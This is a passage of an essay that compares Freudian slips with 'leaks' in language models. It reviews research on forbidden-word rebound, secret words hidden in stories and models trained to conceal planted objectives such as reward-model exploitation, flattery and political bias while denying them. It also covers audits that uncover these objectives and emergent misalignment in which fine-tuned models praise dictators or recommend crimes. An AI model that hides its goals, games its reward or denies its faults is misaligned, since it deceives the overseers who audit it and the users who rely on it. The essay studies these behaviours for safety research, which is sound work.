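His example was an elderly man who fell asleep whenever stock market reports came on the radio. A psychiatrist suggested that this expressed difficult feelings about his father. The man then remembered his father telling him, more than fifty years earlier, to listen to such reports. Grünbaum suggested that the man might have been bored, and that the psychiatrist might have put the idea into his head. Nagel answered that the psychiatrist already knew of the man's mixed feelings about his inherited wealth, and that the memory fitted with those feelings.

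Nagel is right about much of everyday life. We don't need a survey to know why someone opened an umbrella in the rain. But we already know that people open umbrellas on purpose, to stay dry. With a slip, we are trying to find out whether the words served any purpose at all. Being able to make sense of the words is weak evidence that they did, because it is so easy to do, as the stories about *exoriare* show. The London Review of Books review of *Philosophical Essays on Freud* accepts that an interpretation can be supported by how well it fits together, without any general law, but questions whether Freud's interpretations are supported in this way.

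### One slip, two good explanations

According to Butterworth, the psychologist Andrew Ellis reexamined Freud's collection of slips in 1980, the size of which Freud's defenders sometimes cite, and found that most were of ordinary types. One woman said that everyone in her family possessed *Geiz* (greed) when she meant *Geist* (cleverness). Sound-based word substitutions like this one are common in every collection of slips. Ellis also called Freud's theory untestable, but thought it would translate fairly easily into models of speech in which two messages compete.

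Butterworth finds that conclusion curious, but its two halves are compatible, because an ordinary type of error can still have an unusual cause. *Geiz* and *Geist* sound alike whether or not the woman was ashamed of her family, and Freud reported that she did turn out to reproach her father for greed. Ellis's work removes one argument for Freud, that his examples need a special mechanism. It can't show how many of them were leaks, because that depends on how often people without the hidden thought make the same mistakes.

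In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman describes a slip of his own. While leading a conference discussion about the representation of knowledge, he said that a paper "tells us nothing of the reputation", paused, and corrected himself to "representation". A Freudian would say that Norman was worried about the speaker's reputation. Even if he was, the two words were also easy to confuse, because they begin and end alike, are both nouns, and both make a grammatical sentence.

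Norman concluded that most slips have several causes. He may well be right, in which case finding one good explanation doesn't rule out another. But this also makes it tempting to add a hidden concern to the explanation of every slip, since the similarity of the words can never exclude one. The test is whether Norman would have said "representation" if he had had no doubts about the speaker. He could tell us whether he had doubts, but even he couldn't know by introspection what he would have said without them.

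In their 2022 review of evidence from experiments, accident research and psychotherapy, Poscheschnik and Crepaldi conclude that the evidence seems to support psychodynamic hypotheses "to some extent". They list associative links and favourable conditions among the causes of a Freudian error, along with repression and unconscious conflict. Meringer would have accepted the first two, so evidence for the combined account isn't necessarily evidence for repression. We also can't tell from this evidence which individual slips a hidden thought caused.

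### Five tests for a leak

Some of the evidence for a leak comes from comparing rates, which takes many errors. For a single slip, an observer can usually look only for separate evidence of the thought and for what the person does later. It would be reasonable to call an error a leak if it did well on most of these tests:

1. The suspected content appears more often than in a matched baseline. The comparison should be with people who don't have the thought but are trying to say the same words in the same conditions. An average rate for all slips won't do, because "sign" and "resign" are easier to confuse than most pairs of words.

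2. The content appears more often when someone makes the thought more active. The electricity slips of men expecting a shock pass this test, even though the men had nothing to hide.

3. The content appears more or less often when the effort to withhold it changes. Speakers gave away a hidden triangle more often when they had to conceal it. A fall would also be informative, because it would suggest that the effort was holding the content back. If nothing changes, the error could still be a leak.

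4. Independent evidence shows that the person has the thought. A letter written before the slip is better than an association produced afterwards. The young man's fear of a pregnancy passes, because he confirmed it. The contempt that Freud attributed to the after-dinner speaker does not.

5. The thought predicts other behaviour. If the colleague who said "resign" wants to leave, he should be more likely than similar colleagues to apply for other jobs. Observers should make the prediction before they look, and should use colleagues who seemed equally restless before the slip as the comparison. If he happily agrees to stay for another five years the following week, "resign" was probably noise.

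## Do language models leak what they are told or trained to withhold?

A language model writes by calculating how likely each word (or piece of a word) is to come next, choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Post-training adjusts those probabilities so that the model answers like an assistant and behaves in preferred ways. This makes some continuations much less likely but does not necessarily remove what the model learned earlier.

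Researchers can test whether a secret caused a model's slip by removing it from the prompt, the text the model responds to, and running the model again, which they can't do with a person's suspected thought. They can also choose the secret themselves, so they don't have to infer it from the error.

### Irrelevant words in the prompt

The simplest experiments involve no secret. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that irrelevant details in a prompt influence what models write next. If the prompt mentions that a man likes yellow, for example, the model may make him a school bus driver. They called this semantic leakage and measured it in 13 models. It is noise rather than a leak, because nobody wanted the model to withhold the colour. It resembles slips in which a speaker says a word from a nearby poster.

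This carry-over may not even be an error. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) suggests that it may help keep a text coherent. If a story mentions that a man likes koalas, his favourite food might reasonably have something to do with them. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested this with prompts in which a different person likes koalas, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is…". The mention of koalas still influenced the answer. The models therefore weren't just inferring a man's favourite food from his love of koalas, but they may have been continuing a theme, as neighbouring sentences usually do in real texts.

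These results support something like the activation claim for models. The concealment claim requires an instruction to hold something back.

### "Do not mention sheep"

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the kind of rebound Wegner reported in people. They gave nine models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by distracting text of various lengths. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word coming next, without having the models write anything.

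Some of the distracting text was about the topic, such as a sentence about cows and pigs, some was grammatical filler, and some repeated the surrounding text. In most models the forbidden word became more probable, with the largest increase after text about the topic and the smallest after repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

Mann and colleagues compared this with the word's probability after the longest distractors, when they assumed the instruction had largely worn off. But "Do not mention sheep" contains the word "sheep", and having just read a word can make a model more likely to produce it. The result could therefore come from the recent mention, whose influence gradually fades, rather than from the prohibition. They also used prompts without the instruction, but those leave out the word too. To show that the prohibition matters, they would need a prompt that mentions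 sheep without forbidding the word.

They write in their abstract that longer distractors strengthen the rebound, but their detailed results show that it fades. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, the rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distractor lengths. This looks like the opposite of what Wegner predicted for mental load, although a model reading more text may not be much like a person trying to remember a telephone number.

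The researchers also examined the attention heads in one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. These components determine which earlier words influence the next one, and the model has many of them in each of its 32 layers. The researchers disabled the heads one at a time and found that about 27% made the forbidden word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. Between 15 and 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest suppressors were mostly in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers in layers 12 to 17, so the amplifiers could partly undo what the suppressors had done.

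The amplifiers may simply make any recent word more likely, so the suppressors and amplifiers may not be comparable to a censor and a thought that gets past it. Disabling the same heads when the prompt mentions sheep without forbidding the word would show whether they have anything to do with the prohibition.

### Forbidden, requested or never mentioned

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included the comparison that Mann and colleagues lacked. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 17 concepts, using prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" with different instructions added, and scored how close each response was in meaning to the concept.

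| Instruction, using the white bear as the example | Texts that named the concept | Average similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include a white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention a white bear | 0% | 0.284 |
| Do not mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 |

When language models were told not to write about a concept, they avoided naming it, but their texts were slightly closer to it in meaning than texts written without any instruction. In matched comparisons, the difference was 0.012 (p = 0.008), a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept. When self-harm was forbidden, for example, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

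The rate in the table is zero because the researchers excluded texts that named the forbidden concept. They analysed 375 texts in this condition and 408 in each of the other three. If all 33 missing texts named the concept, the true rate was about 8%, close to the 10% without any instruction.

The flower condition is a bigger problem, because forbidding flowers brought the texts closer to the white bear than forbidding the bear did. This may be partly because the researchers kept texts that named the bear in the flower condition. But they also kept such texts in the condition with no instruction, and the flower texts were closer to the bear than the texts from that condition too. Any prohibition may change how the model writes, perhaps by making its writing more detailed, and this could explain all of the small increase.

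Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained probes, simple classifiers for detecting a concept from the model's internal activity. A probe might succeed merely because the prompt contains the word, so in one version they forbade a description instead ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"). On average, the probes scored 0.14 when the concept was absent, 0.55 when it was forbidden and 0.77 when it was requested. The order was the same for two other models, Mistral and Gemma.

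A strong white bear effect would have made forbidden concepts easier to recover than requested ones. This happened in some layers, and some attention heads showed a similar pattern, but requested concepts were usually easier to recover, which matches results in people without a mental load. A model has to process a prohibition to follow it, which helps explain why forbidden concepts still scored high. The high score doesn't show that the model is about to mention the concept.

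### A secret word in a story

When Holtzman and West made "violin" the secret word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described someone drawing a bow across a slender stringed instrument. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

The researchers measured how much the stories revealed by showing a reading model two stories with different secrets and asking which one went with a particular word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often the reading model was right under each of two instructions.

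| Writer | Told not to mention or hint at the word | Told to avoid everything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

Scores well below 50% are also informative, because a reader that is wrong 75% of the time would be right 75% of the time if every answer were reversed. With the stricter instruction and the secret "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and then drives off at high speed.

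But a reader would have to know the writer was avoiding the word. In a harder version, with up to 20 guesses and no list of candidates, the reader named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the stricter one.

Sonnet's stories show that a single text may reveal little about a secret. Under the stricter instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, for secrets as unrelated as "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Only a reader who knew how often Sonnet writes about lighthouses would notice that one was missing.

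Opus told the same short joke, about atoms, for 11 of the 15 secret words, so a reader couldn't match jokes to words. When it had no secret, it always told a different joke, about a library. Anyone who knew this could infer from the atoms joke that Opus probably had a secret, but not what it was.

Each percentage in the table comes from about 420 judgements but only 15 stories, so small differences between models mean little. The main result recurred with other nouns, drawn at random from a frequency list. The reader was right 60–70% of the time with the four models that had leaked most.

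### Does hiding the word make it leak more?

People gave a hidden triangle away more often when they had to conceal it, but in Holtzman and West's experiment, telling language models to keep a word secret usually made them leak it less. When the prompt supplied a word without asking for secrecy, the reader identified the word correctly at least 97% of the time for four of the five models tested. Adding the ordinary secrecy instruction lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of those models, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the fifth model, the reader was correct 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

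This comparison isn't quite right, because a model told "Your word is 'violin'" and then asked for a story will probably treat the violin as the subject. The speakers with the triangle had no such reason to mention the hidden shape. It would be fairer to ask the model to remember the word for a later question, with no need to hide it.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) came closer to this. Peng, Chen and colleagues gave a model a question and its answer, and asked for reasoning that led from the question to the answer. In one condition they also told it not to reveal the answer until the end. The model had the answer and a use for it in both conditions.

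They measured how much the answer influenced the writing by comparing the model's uncertainty about each next word with and without the answer in view:

influence of the answer = average uncertainty without the answer − average uncertainty with it

Telling the model to hold the answer back slightly reduced its use of the answer's wording, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the researchers' scale, but raised the answer's influence from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues explain this with Wegner's theory, suggesting that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it.

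That may be right, but any text written to avoid something depends on that thing, as Opus's story about the furious driver depended on "patience". The extra influence also didn't make the answer easier to work out, since a third measure, of how much the reasoning helped to predict the answer, fell slightly from 52.3 to 50.6. Trying to hide something can therefore increase its influence on a text without making the text more revealing.

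A distraction sometimes worked better. When Holtzman and West told Llama 4 to focus on a second word, the reader's accuracy for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while the second word leaked at 71%. Wegner's dieter hopes for roughly the same effect when thinking about a holiday instead of cake. The distraction worked only partly for most of the other models, and it did not work for Sonnet.

### Characters who know too much

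A model may also have to withhold information because of the character it is playing. In a game, the model often receives a full description of a scene and then speaks as a character who saw or heard only some of it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a character who doesn't understand Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character mentions the mirror and the warehouse.

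The model might occasionally guess such things, so Zhang wrote two versions of every scene that differed only in the hidden object and place. The measure was:

net use = share of replies with the scene's own fact − share with the other version's fact

Net use is the percentage of replies that mentioned the right fact minus the percentage that mentioned the one from the other version. Lucky guesses should be equally common in both, so the subtraction should cancel them out. Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, only 0.3% of replies mentioned the fact.

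The models had generally read the scene correctly. When asked separately about the foreign speech, ten of the 11 correctly answered in at least 87% of scenes that the character couldn't understand it. Net use was still 68 points in the scenes that models had read correctly. In one reply, a model denied that the character understood a word and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though."

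Changing the hidden fact changes the reply, so the fact must be a cause. But the error appears in most replies, so it is hardly a slip. Zhang suggests that the models are instead continuing the scene as fiction usually does, by translating foreign speech for the reader and reporting things the characters missed. When Zhang asked the models to write the character's line as the scene's author, they used the hidden facts almost as often as in role-play.

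Most proprietary models did much better. Net use never exceeded 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and stayed below 10 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character knew, but the figure fell to 3 when Zhang let it reason longer before answering.

Small changes in presentation had large effects. Rearranging the description of who could hear what raised net use from 0 to 62 points in Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, several changes together raised it from 0 to 21 points. A model that withholds a secret in one format may therefore reveal it in another, for reasons that have little to do with the secret.

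The most reliable remedy was to give the model only what its character could perceive, which reduced net use to zero in the open-weight models. Wardlow Lane gave people similar advice, but people can't delete a thought as they can delete text from a prompt.

### Secrets planted in training

In all these experiments, the secret was in the prompt. Researchers can also train a secret into a model, so that it affects the model's answers without appearing in the conversation.

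Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. Some models learned to give hints about a word such as "gold" without ever saying it. Others learned to answer as if the user were a woman, or a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. A third group learned to follow an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing what the instruction meant.

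A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. As a baseline, it saw only a question and the model's reply. In other conditions it also saw readings of the model's internal activity, or text the model had produced outside its usual role as an assistant. With the best techniques for producing such text, the auditor was right more than 90% of the time about the user's gender and the encoded instruction. Random guessing would have got the gender right half the time. Nearly all the techniques worked poorly for the secret word when the researchers asked for it directly.

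The researchers also gave the auditor the same internal readings from the original models, before the secret training. These didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control shows that the useful signal came from the planted secret.

However, finding a secret through an audit is different from overhearing a slip. The auditor succeeded mostly by putting the model in situations where its training to keep quiet worked less well. A model that hints about gold is doing what the researchers trained it to do, so a correct guess from its hints doesn't show that the model revealed anything by accident.

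### Planted objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal an aim rather than a fact. The aim was to exploit flaws in the way the model was scored. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams of human investigators found the objective without knowing in advance what it was.

Four teams and one objective can't show how well audits work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models with 14 behaviours. Some flattered users, some agreed with users who were wrong, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the model's behaviour.

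At least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations that used only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which had a second model generate many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped less.

Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Through conversation, the auditor detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations but agreement with mistaken users in only 17. A model trained to flatter does so openly, even if it denies this when asked, so the auditor could detect flattery without a slip.

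With ten guesses, the auditor is also more likely to be right by luck, especially about common faults such as flattery. Researchers could estimate how much luck contributes by running the same investigation on the original model and counting how often the auditor "found" each behaviour there. Luck is unlikely to explain the detection of rarer behaviours. In one group of 16 investigations, for example, the auditor detected scepticism about AI regulation once through conversation and 15 times with the best tools.

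A model's admission isn't enough to prove that it has a fault. The researchers altered the models' internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, hoping that they would confess. The auditor's success fell to 22.3%, partly because the models often misled it by admitting to faults they didn't have. Researchers can recognise a false confession when they have planted the behaviour themselves, but Freud had no such check when a patient agreed with his interpretation.

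### Are planted secrets easier to find?

A planted behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model, whereas a disposition that develops in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained an early version of their secret-word models on little besides the word, which made the internal methods look unrealistically effective. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training.

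The auditor's success also depended on how researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor in *AuditBench* succeeded in 51.3% of investigations with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and then had more effective training against confessing. We don't know which group, if either, resembles a model that acquires a bad disposition by accident. Such a model might be easier to audit in one respect, since nobody would have deliberately trained it to deny that particular fault.

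Researchers also have to check that they succeeded in planting the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench*. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. This doesn't overturn the main results in *AuditBench*, which come from larger models that did show their behaviours more than the original model. But if an auditor finds no hidden behaviour in a model that failed the check, the training may have instilled very little of it.

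The auditors in these experiments also had the advantage of knowing that someone had planted something. An investigator who starts from an odd output in an ordinary model doesn't know whether it has a hidden cause.

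## Is an out-of-character output from a model a leak or noise?

Nobody has planted a secret in most of the models people use, but those models still occasionally write something bizarre or hostile. Here, an *off-policy output* is one that departs from the behaviour developers wanted post-training to produce. (The term "off-policy" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning.) Some off-policy outputs are bound to occur by chance.

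### Why rare outputs are certain

At each step, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = e^(its score / T) ÷ the sum of e^(score / T) over all words

A language model gives each word a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Because e raised to any power is positive, no word has a probability of exactly zero. At a temperature of 1, a word that scores 11.5 points below the top-scoring word is about 100,000 times less likely, but the model can still pick it.

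Developers usually prevent a model from choosing the least likely words. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that its Claude models choose only among the most likely words whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This prevents a lot of gibberish, but a reply can still become strange through a series of unlikely words. Three words in a row with a 2% chance each would all pass the cut-off, and a model would produce all three about once in 125,000 attempts.

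Suppose a model gives a certain kind of disturbing reply once in every 100,000 replies. Ten million replies would contain about 100 of them. The chance that a test of n replies contains none is (1 − 0.00001)^n.

| Replies tested | Chance of seeing no disturbing reply |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |

A developer who checks 1,000 replies will almost certainly find nothing, even though users will later see about 100 cases. Finding none in 1,000 is good evidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 cases in ten million replies. Users will also share the disturbing replies and ignore the millions of dull ones, as collectors of slips tended to do.

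Rarity alone doesn't show that a strange reply is a leak. Chance explains why one user got the reply and the next one didn't, but not why its probability was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a trillion. Freud similarly argued that fatigue explains when people slip but not what they say.

Researchers can calculate how likely a model is to write a particular reply by multiplying the probabilities of the words in it. They can then compare this likelihood between two versions of the model, even if neither ever produces the reply. Nobody can do this calculation for a person's slip, such as saying "resign" for "sign".

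### A Thai greeting

On 25 August 2025, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on some of the servers running its models. The error occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English might have seen the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of the answer, and others got Chinese characters or obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

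The Thai greeting was noise. The same models did not have this problem on other companies' platforms, so the cause was the servers. The models had learned Thai, but a suppressed greeting isn't needed to explain the output.

Another bug sometimes excluded the most probable word. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Someone reading only the conversations could easily have attributed this to the model's character. Anthropic didn't catch the problems in its own tests, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

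### Insecure code and praise for dictators

Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of examples of computer code with security flaws. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone couldn't explain the change.

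Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, it listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting first. The original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain answers instead of giving it examples to copy (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

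At a rate of 6%, about 60 of 1,000 replies would be misaligned. Random sampling affects which replies are misaligned, but it can't explain why fine-tuning made them so common.

### Did training uncover something or select it?

One reading is that post-training had hidden something hostile and fine-tuning exposed it. OpenAI's researchers found some support for this using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns. They trained it on the base model, the version of GPT-4o before post-training. One of the patterns became much more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. In ordinary documents, this pattern responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains.

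Adding this pattern to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity reduced such answers. The pattern was therefore a cause of the behaviour, and it came from a tool trained on the model before its fine-tuning on bad advice.

Nadaf looked for something similar in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answer twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so differences in internal activity had to come from the description. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. Adding them to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

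This is strong evidence that the model could already represent a reckless speaker, but the effect of removing that ability is less clear. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked learning altogether rather than just the spread of that behaviour to other subjects. The comparison with the security course also failed in this model, where Nadaf's judge rated 1.8–5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

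Nadaf also started from a model that had already gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show where the reckless speaker came from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns for character traits form early in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and can still steer the finished model.

A model that can represent a hostile speaker isn't necessarily hostile. A novelist may be able to write a convincing poisoner without wanting to poison anyone.

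Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines a helpful one, which they call the Assistant. In their view, further training acts as evidence about who the Assistant is. If a model is trained to slip security flaws into code without being asked, it shifts towards a malicious character, because someone who does this is more likely to be malicious. The same inference doesn't apply when the flawed code is requested for a security course, since someone who provides it is only being helpful.

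The same account explains a less sinister result. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can make it state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Few people would conclude from this that the model had a hidden nineteenth-century persona all along, so we need some further reason to conclude from the insecure code that the model was secretly malicious.

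Another of Nadaf's results fits this account. Spreading a fixed amount of bad training data over four subjects produced more misalignment than the comparisons predicted. If training is evidence about a character, bad advice on several subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount on one.

Experiments count against a simple version of the idea that fine-tuning uncovers a hostile speaker beneath the Assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that weakening many helpful-assistant patterns in the original model made it misaligned only to a limited extent. If those patterns had been covering up a hostile speaker, weakening them should have had more effect. Another result does fit the idea, since fine-tuning also weakens some of these patterns, and strengthening them again can make the model behave well.

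In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the hostile characters to particular texts. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with the relevant patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. It seems to matter whether the Assistant is the one giving the bad answers.

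*Story Imprinting* (2026), however, reports that assistants can pick up traits from third-person stories about human characters. The two results may be compatible, because the effect in *Story Imprinting* involves characters who resemble the assistant, and a villain in a random web document may not. If so, training can give the Assistant a trait without any direct evidence that the Assistant has it, which is closer to creating a persona than to uncovering one.

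Removing material from pre-training doesn't settle whether an out-of-character output is a leak or noise. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that all four of its models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including one trained on filtered data and one given extra examples of well-behaved AI. The filtered model's misalignment would be surprising if its hostile answers came from the material the filter removed. But the paper mainly concerns the effects of text about AI, so the filter may have left many human villains in the data.

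A third possibility is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful material while training it to preserve its answers in the voices of other characters. If the Assistant still became hostile, a change of persona would be enough to explain the hostility.

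For now, the idea that fine-tuning selects a hostile character explains more of the evidence than the idea that it uncovers hidden hostility. The models could probably write hostile characters before fine-tuning, but these experiments don't show that the original Assistant was suppressing hostility.

A hostile output could still be a leak even after the model has had further training on harmless data. OpenAI found that just 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0% in a model that training on insecure code had made hostile. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further harmless training hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training. A hostile reply from such a model would reveal misalignment that its usual replies don't show.

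### Answers that never come out

A model can also fail to produce something it has learned, even when nobody wants it hidden. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. They say a model has *hidden knowledge* when the classifier ranks correct answers above wrong ones better than the model's word probabilities or stated judgements do.

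One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The language model Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability to each of these answers, while the classifier gave them very different scores.

| Answer | Probability that the model writes it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | 76.1% | 0.024 |
| Volvo | 1.2% | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | almost 0% | 0.465 |

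The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, although it sometimes wrote "Volvo", which the researchers also accepted. The classifier still ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

In 9% of the questions, a model never wrote a correct answer, but the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. A stricter definition, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%, lowered the figure to 7.2%. Some of these cases may be luck, especially if the classifier had only a few different wrong answers to reject. The researchers tested only fairly small models, and the gap between internal and expressed knowledge averaged 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

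Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison is reasonable, but a separate classifier identified the correct answer. When they asked Gemma itself to judge the answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" equally likely to be right.

Given these results, a model's failure to mention something is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. The results also show that content can be hidden without being withheld. Nobody had trained the model to avoid mentioning buses, and "BMW" was a strong competing output.

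### How do these cases do on the five tests?

The tests for a leak give quite different results for the Thai greeting and for emergent misalignment.

| Test | Thai greeting | Hostile answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| More common than in a matched baseline | yes, but because of the servers | yes |
| More common when the content is more active | no evidence | yes |
| Changes with the effort to withhold it | no evidence | partly |
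| Independent evidence of the content | only that the model knew Thai | yes, for an ability to write such characters |
| Predicts other behaviour | no evidence | to some extent |

The Thai greeting is easy to classify, because the only test it passes points to a fault outside the model.

Hostile answers pass more of the tests, but some of those passes are weaker evidence than they seem. Strengthening a model's pattern for a villain makes it write like a villain, just as strengthening a pattern for bread can make it write about bread. This shows what the pattern does, but not that the model was suppressing it beforehand.

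The third test matters most for deciding whether anything was withheld. In OpenAI's experiments, reinforcement learning on incorrect answers caused more misalignment in a version of o3-mini that had not learned to refuse harmful requests than in one that had. This suggests that safety training holds the behaviour back somewhat. But weakening the helpful patterns in a normal model had limited effect, so the evidence is mixed.

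Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Something about the original model therefore affects where the misalignment appears. It could be a disposition, or some questions may give a hostile character more opportunity to show hostility.

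The hidden answer about the Volvo passes the fourth test, since there is internal evidence that the model had learned it. But the error, "BMW", is noise. It doesn't express that answer, and the engine's name is enough to explain it.

### How much is a model like a speaker?

The analogy holds best for the competition between possible continuations. "BMW" and "Volvo" compete in much the same way as *b* and *sh* do in Dell's model of speech, and a small change in their relative strengths can make a rare error common. The randomness differs, because noise in Dell's model disturbs the activation itself, while a language model normally calculates its probabilities first and then draws a word. Setting the temperature to zero, which has no equivalent in human speakers, removes the draw, so the model should always choose the most likely word.

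It is less clear whether models check their words before output. The cut-off for unlikely words is a sort of check, but it is based on probability rather than meaning, so it could remove a surprising compliment and leave a predictable insult. Developers can add a filter, but it would be separate from the model, unlike a speaker's internal monitor.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found something closer to covert editing. They inserted a pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. In many cases where the model answered no, its middle layers had favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection. Later layers then suppressed this signal. Psychologists looked for a similar sequence when they measured skin responses in people who could have made a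 taboo slip but didn't. The model experiment covered only answers to one unusual question, so it doesn't show that models routinely stop embarrassing outputs this way.

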